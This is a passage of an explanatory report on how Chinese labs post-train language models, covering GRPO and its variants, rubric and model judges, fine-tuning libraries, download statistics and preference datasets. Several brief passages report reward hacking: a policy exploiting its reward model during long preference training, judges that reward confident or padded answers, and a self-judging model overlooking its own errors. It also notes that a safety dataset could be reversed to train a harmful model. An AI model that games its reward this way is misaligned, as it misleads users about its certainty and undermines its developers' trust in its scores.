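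Preference tuning happens in the fourth stage. For helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 judge pairs of answers four times each, in random order, and trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The team balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers, much as Zhipu had done for ChatGLM. For harmlessness, it trained a second reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to disturb the reasoning as little as possible, while the safety model scored the reasoning too.

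The fourth stage used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the policy to exploit the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that this kind of reward became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The scores below show how the model changed during training. AIME measures mathematics, and IFEval measures how well the model follows precise instructions. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, an AI judge compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's.

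| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Most of the reinforcement learning in R1 was capability training, which taught the model to solve checkable problems and had little to do with human preferences or safety. The second stage added 15 points in mathematics and lowered the ArenaHard score. The final stage added less than 2 points in mathematics but 25.5 on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. The published scores cover the whole stage, so the exact contribution of the 400 preference steps can't be determined from them, but it was probably most of the gain. A developer who copies only the second stage gets a better reasoner with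 almost none of the alignment.

### Length and difficulty: Dr. GRPO

R1's success led many groups to try GRPO, and they soon found faults in it. One of the first corrections came from Singapore in March 2025. Liu and colleagues, mainly at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, identified two biases in the formula and named their version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

The first bias comes from dividing by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is penalized 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Some of the increase in the length of R1-Zero's answers may have come from this bias rather than better reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes the division.

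The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. When rewards are either 1 or 0 and a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the answers are correct and shrinks towards zero for very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 48% of the total for a group with eight correct. Without the division, the figure would be 23%. Dr. GRPO therefore subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

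The extra weight may not be a fault, since a developer may want the model to learn more from hard questions. The length bias is more clearly a mistake. In the Singapore group's tests, removing both terms gave about the same accuracy with shorter wrong answers.

### Clipping and uninformative groups: DAPO

DAPO, also from March 2025, was a joint project of ByteDance's Seed team and Tsinghua University. *APPO* (2026), a later paper on training agents, attributes to DAPO four changes that addressed unstable training and entropy collapse, in which the policy puts too much probability on a few outputs and stops trying different solutions.

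DAPO's first change is to raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 while keeping the lower one at 0.2. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 0.024 if it starts at 0.02, but beyond 0.96 if it starts at 0.8. The limit is therefore much tighter for unusual tokens, which may begin a new line of reasoning. DeepSeek had raised the limit much further in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, because tighter limits cut off the learning signal for many tokens. It set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the clip applies.

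DAPO's second change is to discard groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong and keep sampling until the batch is full. Such groups have no effect on training, and they become more common as the model improves. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO to train mathematical reasoning, states that each group must contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so that a long answer counts in proportion to its length, and it reduces an answer's reward more the closer the answer gets to the length limit. The developers removed the KL penalty too, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

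*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three methods to the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits it, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

### Mixture-of-experts models: GSPO

Most of the largest Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token. After a training update, the router may send the same token to different experts. The token's probability can then jump for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned, which makes GRPO's token-by-token ratios noisy. Alibaba's Qwen team found that one update could change about 10% of the experts a model used for the same answer. The team had earlier handled this by recording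 the router's choices and replaying them during training, which took extra memory and communication.

The team published group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) in July 2025. It replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a four-token answer has ratios of 2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.9, GRPO treats the probabilities of two tokens as having changed a lot. The geometric mean is 0.997, so GSPO treats the answer as almost unchanged. GSPO then clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The argument for this is that the reward applies to the whole answer, so the correction should too.

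### Keeping rare tokens: CISPO and SAPO

*MiniMax-M1*, the June 2025 report on the Shanghai company's first large reasoning model, introduced CISPO to preserve rare but important steps in reasoning. Words such as "wait" and "however" often mark the point where a model reconsiders. They have low probabilities at first, so they hit the clipping limit after a single update and then drop out of the calculation for the rest of the batch. CISPO caps the weight of such a token but keeps the token in the calculation. Each token contributes

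$$\text{sg}\big[\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\big]\,\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where "sg" means that training treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. A token that has already moved too far therefore still receives a push, though a limited one.

Alibaba's soft adaptive policy optimization (SAPO), from November 2025, also avoids the sudden cutoff. It multiplies each token's contribution by a weight that is largest when the token's probability has not changed and shrinks smoothly as the probability moves away from its old value. The weight shrinks faster for tokens in answers with negative advantages. Making one token less likely spreads probability over the thousands of others in the vocabulary, most of them irrelevant, and the Qwen team found that these updates caused more instability.

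| Variant | Maker | Main reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. GRPO | Sea AI Lab and partners, Singapore | 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, after 27 hours on eight A100 chips |
| DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua University | 50% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, against 30% for plain GRPO |
| CISPO | MiniMax | Matched DAPO on the same base model in half as many steps |
| GSPO | Alibaba | Stable mixture-of-experts training without replaying the router's choices, and better scores than GRPO for the same computation |
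| SAPO | Alibaba | Longer stable training and higher accuracy than GSPO and GRPO on a comparable budget |

These results come from the teams that developed the methods, who had more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. DAPO's gain of 20 points is still too large to dismiss. The largest part of it, about 8 points, came from discarding uninformative groups.

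In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study done mostly at Meta, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test design choices. They found that two later methods, CISPO and GSPO, reached higher final performance than DAPO's objective, and they chose CISPO for their own recipe.

### Who adopted which parts

Chinese labs have mostly used GRPO as a base and changed the parts that caused problems. Alibaba used it for the reasoning stage of Qwen3 in spring 2025. In that stage, 170 training steps on fewer than 4,000 questions raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Alibaba switched to GSPO for the Qwen3 updates that summer and used SAPO for the Qwen3-VL vision models. MiniMax kept CISPO for M2.5 in February 2026.

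Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) is the clearest example of a recipe that combines several laboratories' work. The reasoning stage starts from DeepSeek's GRPO, with groups of 32 answers. Its clipping limits are 0.2 and 0.28, the same as in ByteDance's DAPO, and it has no KL penalty. It also uses Ant Group's IcePop, because laboratories generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and small numerical differences can give the same token different probabilities in each. IcePop ignores a token if the two probabilities differ by more than a set factor, which is two in GLM-5.

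The Z.ai team had a related problem in the part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to read. Fast versions of this step could give slightly different results each time, and training collapsed within a few steps. Switching to a slower version that always gives the same result fixed the problem. Such details rarely appear in an algorithm's formula, so another team could lose weeks looking for the cause.

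Moonshot used a slightly different algorithm, which it had developed for Kimi k1.5. Like GRPO, the algorithm samples several answers and subtracts their mean reward, but it does not divide by the standard deviation. Moonshot published it in the same week as R1, so it was probably parallel work and not a copy of Dr. GRPO. For agent tasks, GLM-5 also subtracts the mean without dividing. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes using the algorithm in a joint reinforcement-learning stage, where the model learns from both real and simulated environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to text and images together. Kimi's launch post for K3 left the training details to a later technical report.

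GRPO spread abroad within weeks of R1's release. In February 2025 Meta used it for SWE-RL, which trained a Llama model to repair software by comparing its changes with those programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-verified version of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. Microsoft used GRPO for Phi-4-reasoning-plus in April. The French company Mistral used it for Magistral in June, with DAPO's higher upper limit, no KL penalty and a filter for uninformative groups. In November the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, combined changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO for Olmo 3.

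These developers all publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how far GRPO has spread among the makers of the strongest closed models.

Developers abroad borrowed GRPO and its variants mostly for reasoning and code. SWE-RL and Magistral adopted techniques from DeepSeek and ByteDance for improving models on checkable tasks, but not R1's reward models for helpfulness and safety. An algorithm's popularity is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's ideas of good behaviour have spread with it.

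### Training behaviour that no program can check

A program can check the number of bathroom tiles but not whether a reply to a worried customer is tactful. For tasks a program can't check, laboratories have increasingly replaced the reward model that outputs one number with a language model that judges the answer. The judge often uses a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for the bleach question might list a clear no, a warning about the gas, and advice for someone who has already mixed the two.

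Moonshot's Kimi K2 judged itself. The model wrote several answers to a request, then compared them in pairs using three kinds of rubric:

- core rubrics, which covered clarity, natural conversation and objectivity
- prescriptive rubrics against common tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good
- rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request

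Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with automatic checks, hoping that a model that had learned to recognise a correct proof or working program would also judge essays better. The company acknowledged that the rubrics could favour confident answers even when the question was ambiguous. A model trained this way may learn to sound more certain than it should, which would make it less truthful.

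Alibaba's general reinforcement learning stage for Qwen3 covered more than 20 kinds of task. Alibaba scored answers with fixed rules where possible, with a language model that compared them to a reference answer, and, for requests with no reference, with a reward model trained on preferences. MiniMax also used language models as judges for M1. It found that the judges gave higher scores to long answers, so its engineers monitored length during training and readjusted the judge when the model being trained started padding its answers.

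GLM-5's training combines three sources of reward because their weaknesses differ. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Conventional reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit. Language-model judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Z.ai also included answers by human experts because training only on model-written text had made the style wordy and formulaic.

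Z.ai has three aims for this stage: basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. Correctness includes avoiding factual errors and hallucinations. Refusing harmful requests is not one of the three aims, whereas R1 was trained with a separate safety reward. Z.ai may handle refusals elsewhere in its training, but at this stage it uses "alignment" mostly to mean giving users answers they find accurate and pleasant.

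DeepSeek has gone furthest in removing the separate judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models. The same network writes the answers and scores them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. According to DeepSeek, this gives very robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, though its account of the method includes no figures. But the model may overlook the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as a writer, and having few human annotations gives people fewer chances to notice them.

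### Is GRPO still the standard?

GRPO was still the usual starting point in late 2026, at least in published work. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, writes that the default changed from PPO in early work on language models to GRPO in recent research on reasoning. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) applies GRPO, with little change to the formula, to a research agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (October 2026) uses GRPO both for training and as the baseline for its own methods.

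Many developers use the name GRPO for modified versions of the 2024 formula. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, calls GRPO its core algorithm but takes the higher clipping limit from DAPO and drops the KL penalty. Developers have kept the group average more often than the other original parts. They have removed or replaced the division by the standard deviation, the division by length, the symmetrical clipping and the KL penalty, often several at once.

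GRPO is harder to use for training agents. Writing one answer to a mathematics question takes seconds, but an agent may need dozens of actions, each of which runs real software, and GRPO has to repeat the whole task for every member of the group. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) calculates that the total running time grows with the group size, the number of steps and the time per step, and finds training impractical when each step takes minutes. The reward also gives little information about which action mattered. As *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a good early decision in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the mistake that caused the failure.

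DeepSeek and Z.ai now finish training their models with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. The final model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialists at each token. The V4 report describes distilling more than ten specialists into one model. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used for V3.2. Training one model on many goals in turn can damage what it learned earlier, and distillation brings the separate skills back together.

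GLM-5 uses earlier versions of itself as teachers to recover abilities that later stages had weakened. Each token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05 instead, the advantage is −1.39. Each token gets its own signal, which avoids spreading one reward over a whole answer. Z.ai runs this stage with the same GRPO code but sets the group size to one, because the advantage no longer depends on comparing answers within a group.

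## Training libraries and what repository activity shows

Most developers who train with DPO or GRPO choose the method as a setting in a training library, which is reusable software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, instead of coding it themselves. Chinese teams maintain several of the best-known libraries, and their release notes show when each method became available. LLaMA-Factory, one of the most popular, added DPO about 11 weeks after the DPO paper appeared. The same developers took a year to support GRPO, and did so only after DeepSeek-R1 had made it famous. It is much harder to find out how many people used either method, because GitHub and Hugging Face record training only indirectly.

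### From a formula to a setting

A paper gives a loss function and a few recommended settings. A developer who wants to use DPO also needs code that loads preference pairs, puts them in the model's chat format, computes probabilities under both the policy and the reference model, and divides the work among several chips. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil a training run without producing an error message.

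For DPO, much of this work went into TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a library that Hugging Face maintains. The notes for the TRL release that added DPO, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, list the original code and four follow-up changes to it. One made sure all the data in a batch was on the same chip, and another fixed the logging.

Other libraries then put a simpler interface around TRL's code. LLaMA-Factory uses TRL's trainers for RLHF and DPO (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, *LLAMAFACTORY*, 2024). In late 2023, a user could start DPO by putting `--stage dpo` in a command. The library's published example was almost the same as its command for supervised fine-tuning, apart from the starting model, the dataset and a lower learning rate.

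The dataset in that example, `comparison_gpt4_en`, consists of English answers that GPT-4 had compared, so anyone who copied the command adopted GPT-4's preferences along with the algorithm. The GRPO example in Qwen's *ms-swift*, a guide to Alibaba's own library, trains a 7-billion-parameter model on one chip, using about 42 gigabytes of memory. The model writes four answers to each mathematics question and gets rewards for a correct result and the right format. This is close to how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The example has no reward for helpfulness or harmlessness. Users can change these settings, but many probably start from the example.

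Small settings can also pass from one library to another. The GSPO recipe in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of TRL's documentation, turns off the KL penalty, citing a comment on a proposed code change to verl, ByteDance's reinforcement-learning library.

### LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift

LLaMA-Factory began in May 2023, and most of its lead developers were at Beihang University in Beijing. It lets people fine-tune a model from a web page without writing code. It also converts datasets with different layouts into one format, so a developer can use the same preference pairs to train a Llama, Qwen or ChatGLM model.

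Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-Factory with four other fine-tuning libraries in 2024. It was the only one that offered RLHF, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO is related to DPO but needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and ORPO works without a reference model. Since TRL supplied the trainers for all four methods, LLaMA-Factory's advantage came mostly from convenience and lower memory use.

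LLaMA-Factory's developers did make one notable change to RLHF, which was to run it with a single pretrained model. PPO normally needs four models in memory, which is too much for a home computer. LLaMA-Factory instead attaches adapters, small sets of extra weights that it can switch on and off, to one model. It trains one adapter and a scoring layer as the reward model, then a second adapter and scoring layer with PPO. Switching the adapters lets the same model serve as policy, critic, reward model or reference model. Zheng and colleagues believed this was the first method to support RLHF on consumer hardware.

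Adapters also save memory in ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA Factory's *Unified Efficient Fine-Tuning of 100+ LLMs* estimates that training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 120 gigabytes of memory, while training an adapter on a heavily compressed copy takes about 6, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

ms-swift comes from Alibaba's ModelScope. The repository index Ecosyste.ms gives its star and fork counts. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code that someone can modify.

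| | LLaMA-Factory | ms-swift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars | 43,283 (7 March 2025) | 13,791 (18 April 2026) |
| Forks | 5,299 (7 March 2025) | 1,362 (18 April 2026) |
| Preference tuning | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO (April 2025) | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, CPO (June 2026) |
| GRPO and related methods | None; the team announced a separate library, EasyR1 (April 2025) | GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, SAPO, CISPO, RLOO, Reinforce++, CHORD (June 2026) |

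The LLaMA-Factory counts come from an older Ecosyste.ms page and are probably well below the current figures. The list of ms-swift's methods comes from ModelScope's *Quick Start*.

ms-swift includes work by several competing companies. A developer can switch between DeepSeek's GRPO, ByteDance's DAPO, MiniMax's CISPO and Alibaba's own GSPO and SAPO without changing libraries. Its development is quite concentrated, however. In one count by Ecosyste.ms, 45 people had made 1,126 changes to the code, about half of them by a single contributor.

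Both libraries work with Chinese infrastructure. ms-swift downloads models and datasets from ModelScope unless the user asks for Hugging Face, and LLaMA-Factory added ModelScope as an option in December 2023. Both also run on Huawei's Ascend chips. But both still depend on American software, as each lists TRL among its requirements.

### Libraries for large reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement learning is harder to build into a library than DPO, because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. Separate programs usually generate the answers and update the weights, so the library has to copy the new weights to the generating program after each update. If it schedules the work badly, expensive chips sit idle.

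OpenRLHF, a community project, runs the policy, critic, reward model and reference model on different groups of chips and uses the popular program vLLM to generate answers. ByteDance's verl can alternate the same chips between generating answers and training. ByteDance and Tsinghua built DAPO's published training code on verl, so other teams could run the algorithm on the same software.

Ant Group's inclusionAI team released AReaL in full in February 2025, according to Ant Ling. An ordinary system waits for every answer in a group to finish before training on them, even if 15 are done and the sixteenth still has thousands of tokens to go. AReaL avoids this wait by running generation and training at the same time, but some of the answers it trains on then come from a slightly outdated version of the policy.

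The laboratories also publish libraries built for their own models. Z.ai developed slime and used it for the GLM models, and Alibaba developed ROLL. Developers who adopt these libraries get code that a laboratory has already tested at scale, but a student with one graphics card has little use for it. LLaMA-Factory's developers tried to address this with EasyR1, which adapts verl to make GRPO training easier.

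### How Chinese methods entered TRL

TRL began as a library for methods that came mostly from American research, but it now includes many Chinese ones. Version 0.26.0, released in December 2025, added CISPO, SAPO and DeepSeek's correction to the KL penalty, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. TRL had already added an experimental version of Alibaba's GSPO.

Adoption by researchers abroad seems to have helped CISPO, a method from the Shanghai company MiniMax, get into TRL, an international library. The TRL release notes cite both MiniMax's paper and the later study by Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, that adopted the method, and they list the addition under "ScaleRL", the name of that study's recipe. Foreign adoption wasn't necessary for SAPO, which TRL added within weeks of Alibaba's paper.

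In the same release, TRL's developers moved PPO, KTO and ORPO to an experimental part of the library, where code is less certain to stay the same. GRPO stayed in the main part and gained support for training models that use tools. By August 2026, Hugging Face was presenting GRPO as one of TRL's main trainers. Developers in any country who open the library today will therefore find DeepSeek's GRPO more easily than PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

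### How long the libraries took

The table gives the earliest support documented in the release notes. "By" means the library had the method on that date and may have had it earlier.

| Library | DPO (paper: 29 May 2023) | GRPO (paper: 5 February 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRL | Probably by 11 August 2023 | Around January 2025 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 11 August 2023 | 24 February 2025, in EasyR1 |
| ms-swift | By 24 July 2024 | 12 February 2025 |

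The TRL dates are estimates. LLaMA-Factory relied on TRL's DPO trainer, so TRL probably had it by the time LLaMA-Factory announced DPO support. The best evidence for GRPO is a list of posts in Hugging Face's *TRL* that includes Open-R1, a project to reproduce R1, on 28 January 2025. The ms-swift date for DPO is when the library extended preference tuning to models that handle images, and it may well have supported text models earlier. The evidence for the larger libraries is looser still. OpenRLHF offered DPO by May 2024, and verl could run GRPO-style training by March 2025, when DAPO appeared.

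LLaMA-Factory became faster at adding variants of DPO. It added a setting for KTO about 15 weeks after the paper appeared, for ORPO after 19 days and for SimPO after three days. These methods mostly change the loss function, so developers can reuse most of the DPO code.

Lack of interest seems to explain the delay in supporting GRPO better than its need for sampling does. Sampling was part of the reason, but LLaMA-Factory already supported PPO in 2023, and PPO requires sampling as well as a critic. For most of 2024, GRPO was known mainly from a paper about a small mathematics model. ms-swift added it about three weeks after R1 came out, and EasyR1 followed within another two weeks. DeepSeek had published the formula a year earlier, so the change came because R1 was successful and people wanted to copy it.

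Laboratories used some methods before public libraries supported them. Alibaba reported in December 2024 that it had used GRPO for Qwen2.5, two months before its own public library added support. The date a library added a method therefore shows when the method reached students, small companies and hobbyists, but can be a poor guide to when a large laboratory adopted it.

### What download counts show

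*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of which models people download. It is based on Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Hugging Face's own labels often omit how a developer trained a model, so the team hired trained annotators to record the architecture, training methods and data sources of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The sample included 2,875 different models and covered about half of all downloads.

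| Feature of the model | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Adapters and similar methods | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Compression (quantization) | 0.0% | 12.2% |

RLHF models' share of downloads rose about fortyfold but still looks tiny, largely because the total includes image generators, speech models and software that sorts text into categories. Models with the architecture of modern chatbots made up only 20.8% of downloads in 2025. If nearly all the RLHF models were of this type, they accounted for about a fifth of the type's downloads.

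Even a fifth is probably too low, because most chat models go through some preference tuning, but annotators can record it only if the developer documented it. The category also doesn't show whether a developer rewarded safe answers or merely pleasant ones. The category is good evidence that alignment training became more common among popular models, but weak evidence of how common it is.

The same study found that Chinese organisations had overtaken American ones, with 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 against 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for about 14%. Over the whole period since 2020, American organisations had 27.5% of downloads and Chinese ones had 6.3%.

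These shares leave out a good deal of Chinese influence. Longpre and colleagues did not assign countries to individual users, who accounted for another 33.8% of recent downloads. International online groups accounted for 23.8%. Many of these groups compress or repackage other developers' models, and one of the ten most downloaded recent models was a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. That version's downloads do not count towards China's share in this ranking.

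Other counts agree about who is ahead but not by how much:

| Source | What it counts | China | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all types of model less than a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face's spring 2026 review | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| *The ATOM Report* | All downloads of selected language models up to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |

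The Hugging Face figures come from a summary in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. *The ATOM Report* (2026) focuses on selected language models, because small special-purpose models can otherwise dominate the totals. It dates China's lead over the US to late July 2025. China's advantage is 8% by Longpre and colleagues' count and 59% in *The ATOM Report*, so the figure depends heavily on what researchers include.

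Some downloads are automated. For example, vLLM's tests repeatedly fetch OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old. This removes much of the automated traffic, but also real use of older models, including any that developers still fine-tune.

Most people who download a model probably never train it. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 662 Hugging Face discussion threads and found 67 about training or fine-tuning and 121 about getting a model to run.

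### Family trees and contributors

Derivative models seem more relevant here, since someone has at least changed the original. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family.

But a derivative need not involve any new alignment training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models to trace which ones descended from which. One IBM model in the data has 18 direct descendants, of which 13 are compressed copies and 5 are fine-tuned. If Qwen's family is similar, most of its derivatives have much the same alignment training as the original.

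Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are. They compared the words in the models' metadata (labels such as licence, language and task), giving more weight to rare words. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Developers who fine-tune a model seem to change its labels in similar ways, for example by moving to English only or to a more permissive licence.

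The study compared descriptions of models, not their behaviour, so this may not be evidence that techniques spread between developers. Two people who use the same library may have similar labels on their models because the software fills them in. A fine-tuned model can also keep its parent's label when it no longer refuses the requests its parent refused.

A different approach is to count the people who write the software. Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025) selects 114 projects by OpenRank, a measure of influence based on how developers collaborate on GitHub. With data up to 1 August 2025, it lists verl among the projects with the most noticeable growth. Across the projects in this and an earlier edition, the authors found locations for 124,351 developers, about a third of the total. Their contributions divided as follows:

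- United States: 37.4%
- China: 18.7%
- Germany: 6.5%

China is clearly second, but developers who state their location may differ from those who do not. The projects also include coding assistants, databases and general computing tools, so the shares are weak evidence about alignment in particular. Ant develops some of the software in this field, so it is not a neutral observer.

The figures have also changed in retelling. Chen and Jiang's talk on the study, *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, credited Chinese developers with over 60% of contributions to AI infrastructure. Ant Open Source gives that figure for the US and China combined, which is much more plausible because China's share across all the projects is under 19%.

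### Traces in the model files

Stars are an even weaker guide than downloads to how people train models. Ant Open Source notes that closed products such as Cursor and Claude Code collect huge numbers of stars on GitHub pages with little or no source code. LLaMA-Factory's 43,283 stars show that many developers have noticed it, but not whether they used it for DPO, for ordinary fine-tuning or not at all.

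Files that accompany a published model are better evidence. When a user uploads a model through TRL, the library can generate a model card, the page that describes the model. According to one such card on Hugging Face, the developer trained a small Qwen2.5 model using TRL and DPO. The card also cites the DPO paper. Another model on the site includes a training settings file that refers to the DPO code in both ms-swift and TRL. A researcher can identify the method and both libraries from that file even if the developer never mentioned them.

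Counting these traces would give a lower limit on each method's use, but it would overrepresent libraries that leave them automatically. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, and the typical card had about 240 words. Researchers also cannot rely on the name and developer given in a model's replies, because an introductory ms-swift example trains a Qwen model to give new ones in ten minutes on one graphics card.

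The gaps are probably largest for China. ms-swift sends users to ModelScope by default, and none of the Hugging Face studies cover activity there. Companies that fine-tune a model for their own staff or customers often have no reason to upload it anywhere. A bank could download Qwen once and apply DPO to it with LLaMA-Factory, and the only public record would be that download.

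## Preference data, AI feedback and teacher models

Switching from PPO to DPO changes how a model learns from comparisons between answers, but not which answers are preferred. People or another model chose those before training began, and the published algorithm does not include their choices. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) compared two safety datasets from Peking University by training the same small Llama 2 model on each with the same algorithm. The model beat its original version on harmlessness in 63.8% of comparisons after training on the older dataset and in 94.0% after training on the newer one.

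### One pair of answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a choice. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is thorough and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator who wants the more helpful answer should pick the first, and one who wants the safer answer should pick the second. Training on these labels makes the model more likely to comply in the first case and refuse in the second, probably for similar questions outside the dataset too.

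Judges do not always pick the answer that training should favour. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the earliest large public preference datasets, has about 160,000 comparisons. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes how Anthropic collected them. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers talked to a model and picked the more helpful of its answers. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The released data marks the less harmful answer as the chosen one, so developers can train on the labels directly. Dai and colleagues warn that a malicious user could reverse the aims of Peking University's dataset to train a harmful model.

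### Datasets judged by people and by GPT-4

HH-RLHF supplied the comparisons for Fudan University's English reward model in 2023, and researchers still use it. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* applies it to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Volunteers have translated it into Chinese, which is cheaper than collecting new judgements but can introduce errors and unnatural phrasing.

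Tsinghua University's UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to rate four answers to each prompt. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), a reward model trained only on these ratings was over 6.3% more accurate on average than other open-source reward models at predicting human preferences. Adding other open datasets improved accuracy by a further 3.1% when GPT-4 had given each answer a single overall score separately, and by a further 4.2% when it had scored all four together on several criteria. Scoring the answers together may have made GPT-4's standards more consistent.

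Hugging Face then used UltraFeedback to train its chat model Zephyr with DPO. The dataset, compiled at a Chinese university, gave developers abroad preference judgments from GPT-4, an American model, so Hugging Face did not have to collect them itself. *Text2Grad* (2025) used the dataset two years later. Skywork, the AI business of China's Kunlun Tech, has also published preference pairs for training reward models.

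### Chinese-language preference data

Preference data in Chinese is scarcer. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a set generated by its own team with two public ones: Huozi-RLHF, from Harbin Institute of Technology, and Chinese-DPO-Pairs, uploaded by a Hugging Face user. Most of the team worked at Tianjin University and the rest at Xiaomi.

| Dataset | Samples | Different prompts | Judge | Average answer length in tokens |
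| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huozi-RLHF | 16,918 | 3,725 | People | 216 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | 10,735 | 10,717 | AI | 402 |
| TaP | 261,874 | 27,715 | GPT-4 | 983 |

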